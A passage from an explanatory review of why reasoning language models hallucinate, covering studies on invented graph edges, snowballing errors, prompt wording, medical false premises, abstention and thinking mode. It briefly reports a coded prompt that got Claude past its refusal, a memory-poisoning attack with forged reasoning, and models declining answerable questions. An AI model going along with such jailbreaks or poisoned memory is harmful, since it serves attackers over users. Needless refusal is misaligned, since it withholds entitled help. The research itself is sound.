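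### Errors about facts the model has

Missing knowledge cannot explain every false step, because models also misstate information that is in the prompt. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) tested six reasoning models on graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines called edges. The task is to colour the points so that no edge joins two of the same colour, or to answer that this is impossible. Every prompt listed all the edges. Some prompts used numbered points, and others described people who refuse to wear the same colour of shirt as their friends.

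The main set had 500 graphs with eight points and four colours. For almost every model, most of the errors consisted of calling a colourable graph impossible. Many of the traces behind these errors contained edges that were not in the prompt. Each extra edge adds a constraint, so an invented one can make a colourable graph look impossible. The researchers checked how many of the wrong "impossible" answers would have been right if the invented edges had been real. These are the two highest results they highlight and the lowest:

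| Model and wording | Wrong "impossible" answers | Right if the invented edges were real |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, friends | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, numbered points | 39 | 33 (85%) |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta at low effort, numbered points | 143 | 17 (12%) |

In the cases counted in the last column, the model drew the right conclusion about the wrong graph.

A trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that used only final answers. The models had most often invented edges between the points listed last, especially between points 6 and 7. The researchers built colourable graphs that had no edge between those two points and would become uncolourable with one. Almost every model made more errors on these graphs than on other colourable graphs with the same number of edges. This is good evidence that the invented edges cause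 wrong answers.

The cause of the invented edges is less clear. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that the models may not distinguish well enough between the prompt and their own unfinished reasoning. The problem varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort made only two errors in 5,000 attempts on the main set. On harder graphs, with twelve points and six colours, its error rate rose, but only to a few per cent, and most of its wrong "impossible" answers again came with invented edges that would have justified them.

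A model can also misstate a fact it learned in training, even when it answers a separate question about that fact correctly. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* gave 2,500 problems to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and then asked them separately about the facts they had misstated. A much larger Qwen3 model marked the answers, located the errors and wrote the standalone questions. In nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases, the small model got the standalone question right. In the rest, it either lacked the fact or contradicted the context.

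The researchers conclude that the surrounding reasoning interferes with recall, and report a supplementary experiment that supports this. The 70% figure alone does not establish interference, because a model that gives the right date 80% of the time in any setting would also correct most of its errors on a second try. The standalone question may also be clearer than the original step. Asking for each fact many times, inside and outside the chain, would separate interference from chance.

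Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found the same kind of inconsistency in larger models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families. One question describes a physicist who did not formulate the theory of special relativity and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may answer Einstein because "special relativity" and "Einstein" often appear together. When models gave only a name, their error rates on 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

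They also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices in which a familiar association leads to the wrong answer. A similar question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answered "walk", which leaves the car at home. On the 500 questions, the DeepSeek model was wrong 36.4% of the time, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%.

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a mathematical model in which the language model favors the association that is more common in its training text. They assume that the details of the prompt do not change the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the failure they set out to explain. Their tests score final choices rather than the steps of a trace, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning chains. Even so, the tests make it hard to attribute all hallucination to a lack of knowledge.

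### How a false step becomes a premise

Once a model has written 1850, it predicts every later token from text that includes 1850. In the best-known experiment on what follows, from 2023, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*) wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The sets asked whether a number is prime, whether a US state has ever had a senator who attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. They chose questions where supporting a wrong answer would require a specific false claim, such as an incorrect factorisation or a flight that is not on the list.

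GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. Zhang and colleagues extracted such claims and asked the same model about them in a new session, where GPT-4 answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. They call a claim a snowballed hallucination when the model makes it to support an earlier error but rejects it when asked about it separately.

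| Average over the three sets | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2-70B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, plain question | 60.1% | 83.4% | 66.7% |
| False claims rejected when shown separately | 67.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Wrong answers with "Let's think step by step" | 9.4% | 3.9% | 66.9% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to answering before reasoning. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 98.4% of the time. A model does a limited amount of computation before each token. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, this is too little to test a large number for primality or to search a large network of flights. The first word is therefore often a guess, and the explanation then has to agree with it. Training text may also contribute, since authors usually remove their errors before publishing, which leaves few examples of someone abandoning a claim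 halfway through.

The results on primes are weaker evidence of snowballing than they seem, because a model that tended to answer "No" to any question about numbers would produce the same pattern. All the numbers were prime, so "No" was both the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to each follow-up question about a factor. When the researchers repeated the test in March 2024, GPT-4 was wrong about 494 of the 500 primes and then rejected its own factors in 478 of those cases, which is consistent with that tendency. The other two sets avoid this problem because the wrong answer was "Yes" and rejecting the supporting claim required a "No". In the original run, GPT-4 rejected 94% of its invented flights and 74% of its false claims about senators.

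Asking for the steps first greatly reduced the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not the average error rate of LLaMA-2-70B-chat. LLaMA's error rate fell from 97% to 87% on flights and from 53% to 40% on senators, but rose from 50% to 73% on primes.

The errors that remained with the step-by-step prompt still snowballed. GPT-4 rejected 55 of the 58 false claims behind its wrong answers. In one trace, GPT-3.5 wrote that there were three flights from city E when there were two, then listed a flight to city C to reach three. When the researchers combined three questions into one, GPT-3.5 had an error rate of 60% and GPT-4 had 57% with the step-by-step prompt, partly because the models again committed to answers too early. Making the sampling more random did not help.

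These models are all old now, and current reasoning models usually write many steps before they answer. Writing the steps first avoids a premature "Yes" or "No", but a premature intermediate result can have the same effect. A model that states a sum too soon may write an explanation to fit it, as GPT-4 did with its factors.

Anthropic found internal evidence of this pressure towards consistency in a case involving a harmful request rather than a false fact. A coded prompt tricked Claude into starting dangerous instructions that it would normally refuse to give. Features that promote grammar and self-consistency then kept the response going, and Claude refused only after completing a sentence. The case shows that text already written can keep a model from changing course even when some of its internal activity favours a change.

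### When a second look fails

Reasoning models often return to earlier steps, with phrases such as "but wait". *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) examined how this reflection affects false claims. Lu, Liu and colleagues based their questions on Request for Comments documents, which specify internet protocols, so they could check each claim against a source. Some questions were sound, and others contained about three false statements.

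| Average per trace | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers, sound questions | Hallucinated answers, questions with false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| Hallucinated claims | 0.25 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Explicit reflections | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hesitations such as "but wait" | 12.7 | 27.9 | 15.8 |

On sound questions, the hallucinated traces had just over twice as many reflections as the correct ones. This is partly because they were longer, but they also had about 50% more reflections per claim. The comparison does not prove that reflection caused the errors, since a hard question could cause both errors and more reflection. In some traces, however, the model questioned a false claim and then expressed more confidence in it without any new support. In another, it reached a correct claim by reflecting, but then rejected that claim by adding an unreasonable assumption.

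The models adopted 26% of the false statements planted in the questions, corrected 29% and rejected 45%. Sometimes a model identified a planted error but still made up facts that agreed with it. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards whatever fits the prompt. By their criteria, the models consistently resisted the errors in 92 of the 863 questions with false statements and consistently hallucinated in 484.

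Yu and colleagues then corrected a step in hallucinated traces and had the model continue from there. The model accepted 71.8% of the edits, but the hallucinated outcome was reversed in only 22.5% of cases. They note that these percentages come from different aggregates, so dividing one by the other does not give the chance of recovery after an accepted edit. Earlier edits had more effect than later ones. In one trace, the model accepted the correction and dropped a false claim, but kept other errors and still answered wrongly. In many others, it rejected the correction and introduced new hallucinations.

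Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for similar failures inside a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They scored each step by how much the model's predicted words changed across its later layers. They interpret very low scores as a sign of shallow pattern-matching and very high scores as a sign of overthinking. Late steps attended more to earlier steps with these extreme scores in hallucinated traces than in truthful ones. When the score rose sharply from one step to the next, the model had often replaced a correct step with an error while apparently checking it.

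These scores identify suspicious steps that haven't been proved false, so the attention result is only indirect evidence that the model was attending to its earlier errors. Sun and colleagues blame training that rewards only the final answer. Experiments with step-level rewards can test that explanation more directly.

A model may invent facts even when checking a solution. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 finished graph colourings to review. It typically claimed that an edge joined two points of the same colour when none did, and rejected the colouring for that reason. GPT-4 had the full list of edges, as did the reasoning models in the later study, and it made the same kind of false claim.

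### Errors and repairs in numbers

A simple model illustrates how much repair matters. Suppose that each step has a probability *e* of corrupting a sound chain, and that each later step has a probability *c* of repairing a corrupted one. If *p* is the probability that the chain is corrupted after some step, the probability after the next step is *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. For a chain that starts out sound, the probability after *n* steps is

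e/(e + c) × (1 − (1 − e − c)^n).

If each step has a 5% chance of error and later steps never repair the chain, 40% of ten-step chains end up corrupted. If each later step has a 30% chance of repairing the chain, 14% do. These probabilities are illustrative, and no study has measured them.

| Chance of repair per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 33% | 33% |
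| 30% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

Nearly every long chain fails if errors are never repaired, but with even a modest chance of repair, the share of failed chains levels off at *e*/(*e* + *c*) as chains get longer. The argument that long traces must accumulate errors therefore holds only if models almost never repair them. Heyman and Zylberberg saw a considerable number of traces in which the model corrected an edge it had invented, though they did not count them systematically.

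Real errors cluster on hard questions, which violates this model's assumption that errors are independent. If half the questions had a 10% chance of error per step and the other half had none, the average would still be 5%, but only 33% of ten-step chains would be corrupted without repair. An error can also make later errors more likely, as in the snowballing experiments, which raises the figure.

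Whether a model repairs an error also depends on the kind of error. A model can redo a sum, but it is unlikely to recover a date it never learned. Suppose later steps repair 60% of errors in half the chains and none in the other half. The average repair rate is still 30%, but about 24% of ten-step chains end up corrupted, compared with 14% when every chain has the same rate. Improving repair where it already works would then do little for the chains with missing facts. A corrupted chain can still reach the right answer, as the trace with 1850 does when it names the right magazine.

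### Do missing checks cause the invention?

Gaps in knowledge and the incentive to answer explain the first false step in a trace better than the lack of a check does. So do misreadings and misleading associations, which produce errors even on facts the model has. A step can be checked only after the model has written it, so a missing check lets the false date 1850 remain in the trace but does not explain why the model wrote it.

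The claim is partly right for later steps. GPT-4 would probably not have written that 13 × 745 equals 9,677 if a check had stopped it after the word "No". The check could not have prevented that first error, but it could have kept it from leading to another. It would also need to be reliable, and GPT-4 invented edges when it acted as a reviewer.

Yu and colleagues grade the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate as "limited or mixed". The faulty traces studied by Lu and colleagues fit the hypothesis, as do the graph-colouring errors. But longer traces also give a model more chances to correct itself. In one audit, extra thinking improved recall of facts, although traces with a wrong fact led to fewer right answers. The most direct evidence of reuse comes from an attack that put forged reasoning into a system's memory, which the system later relied on. This shows that reuse can happen,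 but not how often models reuse their own errors.

Yu and colleagues propose settling the question by starting every run from the same trace and varying the number of unchecked claims, the amount of verification and the point at which the model stops. Researchers would have to count both corrections and new false claims, because a longer trace can contain more of each.

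## Does the wording of the prompt change how often models hallucinate?

Rewording a prompt can change whether a model reasons through information it has learned, points out a false premise or declines to answer. It adds no new facts, so it cannot give the model a date it never learned. Most tests of wording score only the final answer, and the size of the measured effect depends heavily on the scoring method.

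### Asking for steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares direct answering with three ways of asking for reasoning steps. It tests four open models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral 7B, and a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. None of the prompts included solved examples.

The chain-of-thought prompt was "Think about it step by step." The least-to-most prompt, a lighter version of Zhou and colleagues' method, asked which subproblems the model had to solve first. The "minimum reasoning path" prompt asked the model to fit as many basic operations as possible into each step, which should keep the chain short.

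The models answered questions from the HaluEval, PopQA and TriviaQA collections from memory, and they summarised news articles. Cheng and colleagues scored every output by text matching, which compares its words with the answer key, and by semantic matching, which compares the meaning. The answer "It was the Philadelphia periodical *Arthur's Magazine*" would lose marks under text matching, but probably not under semantic matching.

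| Llama-3.1-8B (% right) | HaluEval | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text matching** | | | |
| Direct answering | 30.3 | 30.3 | 79.4 |
| Chain of thought | 36.6 | 35.1 | 81.6 |
| Least-to-most | 37.0 | 33.6 | 80.0 |
| Minimum reasoning path | 36.0 | 33.0 | 80.5 |
| **Semantic matching** | | | |
| Direct answering | 39.9 | 48.6 | 85.6 |
| Chain of thought | 77.4 | 65.3 | 85.2 |
| Least-to-most | 38.9 | 46.8 | 85.6 |
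| Minimum reasoning path | 78.1 | 68.0 | 85.6 |

On HaluEval, chain-of-thought prompting removed 9% of Llama's errors according to text matching and 62% according to semantic matching. On TriviaQA, which Llama already answered well, it made little difference with either method. It changed the summarising scores by only about one point.

Cheng and colleagues checked the scoring against human labels for 150 answers. The two annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.86), but the automatic scores matched their labels only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.69 (1 is a perfect match). Neither scoring rule was clearly better, so the true gain on HaluEval could be close to either figure.

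Least-to-most prompting did not help Llama under semantic matching, although under text matching it did as well as chain of thought on HaluEval. It helped the DeepSeek model under both rules. On TriviaQA, that model's semantic score rose from 72.3% to 83.3%, compared with 80.9% for chain of thought. Its direct answers were an unusual baseline because the researchers had to suppress the reasoning it was trained to write. The table for this model may contain a copying error, because two semantic scores on PopQA, 64.10 and 64.34, also appear as text-matching scores on TriviaQA.

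A fifth dataset, TruthfulQA, contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Cheng and colleagues scored the answers to these questions with a model they had trained to judge whether each one was true and whether it was informative.

| Truthful answers (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 65.7 | 85.7 | 56.2 |
| Chain of thought | 65.9 | 87.9 | 21.2 |
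| Least-to-most | 74.2 | 80.3 | 25.8 |
| Minimum reasoning path | 52.6 | 83.2 | 22.8 |

Each model responded differently. The minimum-path prompt gave Llama its best semantic score on PopQA but its worst score on TruthfulQA. The DeepSeek model lost more than 30 points with every prompt that asked for steps. About 95% of its direct answers were already informative, so the drop did not come from replacing vague answers with substantive ones. The style of the longer answers may have affected the judge's scores, and only human labels could show whether it did.

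All these results concern final answers. Cheng and colleagues labelled an output a hallucination if its final answer was wrong, and did not check the steps. They would therefore count the trace with 1850 as free of hallucination, and if chain of thought produced more such traces, their results would show only an improvement.

### Fewer errors, but harder to spot

Users can sometimes catch a hallucination from the model's apparent uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues found that asking for reasoning steps weakens this signal. They first gave three of the models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to every option.

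They used a score called AUROC to measure how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, chain of thought | AUROC, direct | AUROC, chain of thought |
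|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.5 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 77.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.2 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 80.8 | 91.6 | 80.0 | 76.1 |

Llama also became more confident. On ARC-Challenge, the entropy of its probabilities, which measures how widely they spread over the options, fell from 24.0 to 6.6. The DeepSeek model ended with even lower entropy than Llama, although it made more errors.

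The drop on ARC-Challenge is the largest but also the least certain. With chain of thought, Llama got only about 27 of the 1,172 questions wrong, so the AUROC could be off by seven points or more. The smaller drop of four points on MMLU is better evidence, because Llama got more than a thousand of its 14,042 questions wrong. The accuracies are surprisingly high for a model of this size, which is a reason to trust the changes more than the levels.

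Part of the drop could occur because writing the steps mainly fixes low-confidence errors, leaving the confident ones, even if no single error has become harder to spot. Plots for the DeepSeek model suggest that this doesn't explain the whole drop. On questions it still got wrong after writing its steps, the model appears to have been more confident than when it answered directly.

Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detection methods on the open-ended questions and the summaries. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 combinations (57%) of model, prompt, dataset, scoring rule and detector. This is not far above the 50% expected by chance if the prompts had no effect. AUROC fell most for methods that prompt the model for its confidence. On PopQA with semantic matching, one such method's AUROC fell from 80.0% to 64.9% for Llama.

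One question was about Walter Matthau's first film. With the least-to-most prompt, a model gave a wrong answer and cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", although it had no access to either website. But its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The invented citation is itself a hallucinated step, and it made the answer look better supported, both to a reader and in the model's self-assessment.

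Methods that sample several answers and compare them performed better. For the Matthau question, the right film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another. The disagreement among samples was a useful warning, but a self-consistency vote would probably have chosen a wrong film. Yao and colleagues did not label the traces behind their votes, so the effect of voting on hallucinated steps is unknown.

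### Step-by-step prompts in medicine

Researchers have tested similar prompts on newer models in medicine. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used the Med-HALT benchmark to compare plain questions with chain-of-thought prompts and with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the question. The system prompt described the model as a medical expert and discouraged it from inventing content.

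Chain-of-thought prompting reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%, which eliminated about three quarters of its errors. Recent general-purpose models were already accurate and improved moderately but consistently. Older models and those specialised in medicine started with much lower accuracy, and the method that helped them varied.

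Kim and colleagues used a medical language model to measure how similar each response was to the reference answer. A response can match that answer closely in wording and subject but get a crucial detail wrong, such as a dose, so a high similarity score doesn't rule out a hallucination. They also defined medical hallucination broadly, as any misleading medical content, so the figures cover more than invented facts.

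The gains were smaller and less consistent in *Med-HEAL* (2026), which tested models on clinical questions about hospital discharge summaries. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy for some models and slightly lowered it for others. A prompt that put the conclusion first raised DeepSeek's score from 76.9% to 78.3% and gave Qwen3 its best score, 94.3%.

When a prompt asks for the conclusion first, the model answers before it writes out its reasoning, so that reasoning cannot improve the answer. Wei and colleagues found that steps written after the answer did not help with maths problems, so the small gains in *Med-HEAL* probably have another cause, such as closer attention to the summary. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 also had little room to improve, since they scored over 89% without any special prompt.

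*Med-HEAL* also tested retrieving similar solved questions and adding them to each prompt as examples. This gave little or no improvement over using no examples. An example shows the model how to answer, but another patient's summary does not contain this patient's medication. Using examples chosen to illustrate known errors, and having the model criticise its own answer, produced modest but more consistent gains. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *HalluClean*, likewise got better results from a planned check than from a plain request to work step by step.

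### False premises and warnings

Some hallucinations start with a false detail in the user's prompt. For example, if a user asks about a disease that does not exist, the model may explain how to treat it. To test this, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated laboratory test, physical sign or medical condition. Physicians validated the cases. The team ran six models in three conditions, which produced 5,400 outputs, and counted an output as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

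With the default settings, the models hallucinated 66% of the time on average. A cautionary prompt reduced this to 44%. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the caution was one line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. In the press release, a senior author says the errors were cut "nearly in half", but the average fell by a third. GPT-4o, the best model in the test, improved more, from 53% to 23%.

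Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token, gave no significant improvement. This fits the idea that elaborating on the fabricated detail was often the most probable response rather than a result of random sampling.

The team later repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A mitigation prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. The prompt did not identify the false detail, so GPT-5 could evidently recognise most of the fabrications, but by default it often did not use that ability.

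This design does not measure the warning's downsides. Every case contained a fabricated detail, so a model that questioned every unusual term would score perfectly, but it would be useless to a doctor asking about a rare but real syndrome. A fairer test would mix real and invented terms of similar obscurity and count how often the warning makes the model doubt the real ones.

Warnings also reduce a related kind of error in models from 2026. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment led by Mount Sinai in which brief safety reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. The rate fell for 19 of the 20 models. The models made these choices in response to prepared clinical instructions, and a potentially harmful choice need not involve a false statement, so the result supports the general value of reminders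 but does not give a hallucination rate.

The way a false claim is presented also affects whether models repeat it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study that tested nine models with more than a million prompts and found that they could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a trade press account of the same study, reports that models generally detected fallacies better when the prompt contained an explicit one than when its wording was neutral. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. A false statement in the flat style of a hospital note may be harder to catch because little in its wording looks suspicious.

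*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) audited five models with 100 orthodontics questions, some of which contained false premises. Forty-five named something that does not exist, so any substantial elaboration on it was unsupported. Allaf and Ozcan point out that a clinician who acts on a fabricated treatment protocol faces a different risk from one who receives a fabricated citation. A warning in the prompt could therefore reduce the number of hallucinations considerably and still leave the most dangerous fabrications in place.

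### Permission not to answer

A prompt can also allow the model to decline to answer. When Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to answer only if it knew, it still invented birthdays, but a stricter instruction can have far more effect. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction that made abstaining an explicit output on three OpenAI models.

In one test, models received 100 TruthfulQA questions without any supporting document, and the correct response was always to abstain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, while GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62 and answered the other 38. A program that always prints "ABSTAIN" would also score 100%, and a model that answered correctly from memory would be counted as hallucinating. The test therefore measures whether models follow the instruction, and is weak evidence of whether they know the limits of their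 knowledge.

Another part of the same study included questions the models could answer from the supplied evidence. The instruction again reduced hallucination to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the two models also declined 10% of the answerable questions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the rate was 6%, and some of its remaining errors came from conflicting evidence.

Multiple-choice tests can offer abstention as an option. *CLEAR* (2026) gave 17 models medical questions with the correct choice replaced by "None of the above". Other versions offered "I don't know" or "I need assistance". Chain of thought made most of the models better at choosing these options when no listed answer was right, and it improved this more than it improved accuracy. In this setting, writing steps seems to help partly because it lets the model detect that none of the answers fits.

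Models can choose an extra option for reasons other than uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to the choices for questions that the models could answer from the material provided, and counted how often they picked it. The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", words that express no uncertainty. This changed the rate at which models chose the extra option by 2.5 percentage points on average, and by at most 6.2.

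If the models had chosen "I don't know" only out of doubt, they should have chosen a meaningless word far less often. Some models apparently pick an extra option because it is there. When adding "I don't know" to a test lowers the hallucination rate, part of the drop can therefore come from questions on which the model had no particular reason to abstain.

### Short answers and neutral rewordings

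Users often ask for a brief answer. If the model responds by skipping its reasoning steps, it is answering directly, and performance should drop most on tasks where the steps help most. Based on Llama's semantic scores, the drop would be large on HaluEval and almost zero on TriviaQA. The snowballing experiments also showed that answering before reasoning can hurt performance considerably.

A brief answer also leaves little room to correct a false premise. If someone asks when an invented disease was first described and wants only a year, the model can't follow that instruction and also explain that the disease doesn't exist. However, these are inferences from experiments on other prompts, and a short answer contains fewer claims that could be false. A direct test would ask the same questions with and without a length limit, and count false claims as well as wrong answers. In the study by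 Omar and colleagues, short cases had slightly higher odds of hallucination than long ones, but that comparison varied the length of the question, not the answer.

Rewording a prompt without changing what it asks for seems to matter less. *HACK* (2025) placed various harmless openings before a question, such as "You are a knowledgeable assistant" or a remark about a school project. The researchers had GPT-4o reword the school-project opening, and a Mistral model showed similar patterns of hallucination with both versions on a set of factual questions. This is one check on one model, but it suggests that the large effects of warnings come from what they ask for rather than their exact wording.

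### Fewer false claims or fewer answers?

A model can hallucinate less because it gets more answers right or because it answers less often. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about people, places and other entities, separates the two by sorting responses into correct, hallucinated and abstained. It compares models rather than prompts, but the same categories can be used to compare any two wordings of a prompt.

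Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description for 38.8% of the entities. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Hallucinated | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Right when it answered | 56% | 40% |
| Score with one point off per error | +8.8 | −19.9 |

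A test that gives credit only for right answers would rank these models equally. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence threshold of 50%, a model loses a point for each error, and Llama ranks well ahead. However, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions in the benchmark, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%. The models could probably have answered some of those questions correctly.

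Of the prompts in this section, step-by-step instructions have the best evidence for increasing the number of right answers. They helped models from several developers on general and medical tests. But the gain varies with the scoring rule, can disappear when models already do well, and applies to final answers rather than to the steps. With these instructions, confidence also became less useful as a warning sign in all three of Llama's multiple-choice tests and in the DeepSeek model, although these were small models.

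Warnings about false details reduced the average error rate across six models and had an even larger effect on GPT-5. Instructions to abstain worked on all three OpenAI models in the one study that tested them separately, but they also reduced the number of useful answers. The other results are narrower. The collapse in truthfulness occurred in a single distilled model, and the benefit of putting the conclusion first comes from a few models on one kind of clinical question.

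For the magazine question, asking for steps may help the model recall 1844 if it has learned the date. A warning may lead it to write that it is unsure, and an instruction to abstain may stop it from naming a magazine. If the model has learned 1850 with high confidence, these prompts are unlikely to correct the date.

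## Does letting a model think longer make it hallucinate more or less?

Thinking mode lets a model write far more than a step-by-step prompt usually produces, but it adds no facts from outside. As with changes to a prompt's wording, its effect depends both on how often the model answers and on how often those answers are wrong:

hallucination rate = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are wrong

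Suppose a model answers 40% of questions and gets half of those wrong, so it hallucinates on 20% of all questions. If thinking longer leads it to answer 80% of questions, with 40% of those answers wrong, it hallucinates on 32% of all questions. It also answers 48% of all questions correctly, up from 20%. Researchers would disagree about whether thinking helped depending on whether they measured accuracy or counted hallucinations. Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from this difference in measurement.

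### Thinking as a way to recall facts

The clearest comparisons switch thinking on and off in the same model, which keeps its training and stored knowledge the same. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. It tested them without a search tool on 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which builds its questions from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

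Most of these questions need only one fact, so there is little to work out in steps. Thinking still raised accuracy for every model on both sets. The team also drew 100 answers per question in each mode and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers was right. The advantage of thinking often grew with *k*, and in some cases thinking nearly doubled the chance for Qwen3-32B. With thinking, models therefore reached answers that they rarely produced directly, even in many attempts.

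One possible reason is that a longer output gives the model more computation before it answers. To test this, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so being in thinking mode does not explain the whole gain. For example, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame when it answered directly or after one "Let me think.", but it gave the right year after many repetitions.

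Scores with real traces were 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of the same questions, so the filler produced most of the gain in single answers. But it never fully matched real traces over many samples, and on SimpleQA-Verified it became less useful beyond about 2,000 tokens. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found no benefit from a row of dots, but they tested models without this kind of training on maths problems.

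The content of the trace matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking and worked much better than filler of the same length. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking. Given the list of earlier kings from its own trace, it correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and Herzig (2026) call such facts "stepping stones" in *Thinking to recall*, a plain-language account of the study.

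### When the recalled facts are false

A model can also state false facts in its reasoning and then base its answer on them. Gekhman and colleagues checked for this in 100 reasoning traces per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second copy of the model, with web search, judged each fact separately. The team discarded traces that contained no facts or had facts that the judge could not determine to be true or false.

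| Right final answers | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with only correct facts | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| Traces with at least one false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |

These gaps of 15 and 39 points are associations. A question about an obscure person is likely to produce both false facts and wrong answers, even if the false facts don't affect the answer.

The team therefore compared traces for the same question, using questions with at least ten traces that contained false facts and at least ten that didn't. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, where a slope of 1 would suggest no effect. However, random error in the accuracy of the clean traces also lowers the slope, and some of those accuracies may be based on only ten traces.

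Another result suggests that the effect within a question is modest. The team calculated that keeping only the traces that recalled facts for each question would give the model an accuracy of 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Keeping only those whose facts were all correct would give 31.3% and 59.8%, just over a point more in each case. Differences between questions therefore probably explain most of the 15- and 39-point gaps. Even the remaining difference might have another cause, such as early confusion about which person the question means. Measuring the effect directly would require inserting false facts into otherwise identical traces.

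Gekhman and colleagues do not report how many traces contained a false fact. If the audited traces were about as accurate as all traces that recalled facts, about three quarters of traces on SimpleQA-Verified and one third on EntityQuestions would contain one. These traces would account for about 65% and 18% of the right answers, respectively. The estimates are rough, since a two-point change in accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified would change the share of traces with a false fact by 13 points. Still, they suggest a trace error rate far above the 4% that Wei and colleagues counted in maths.

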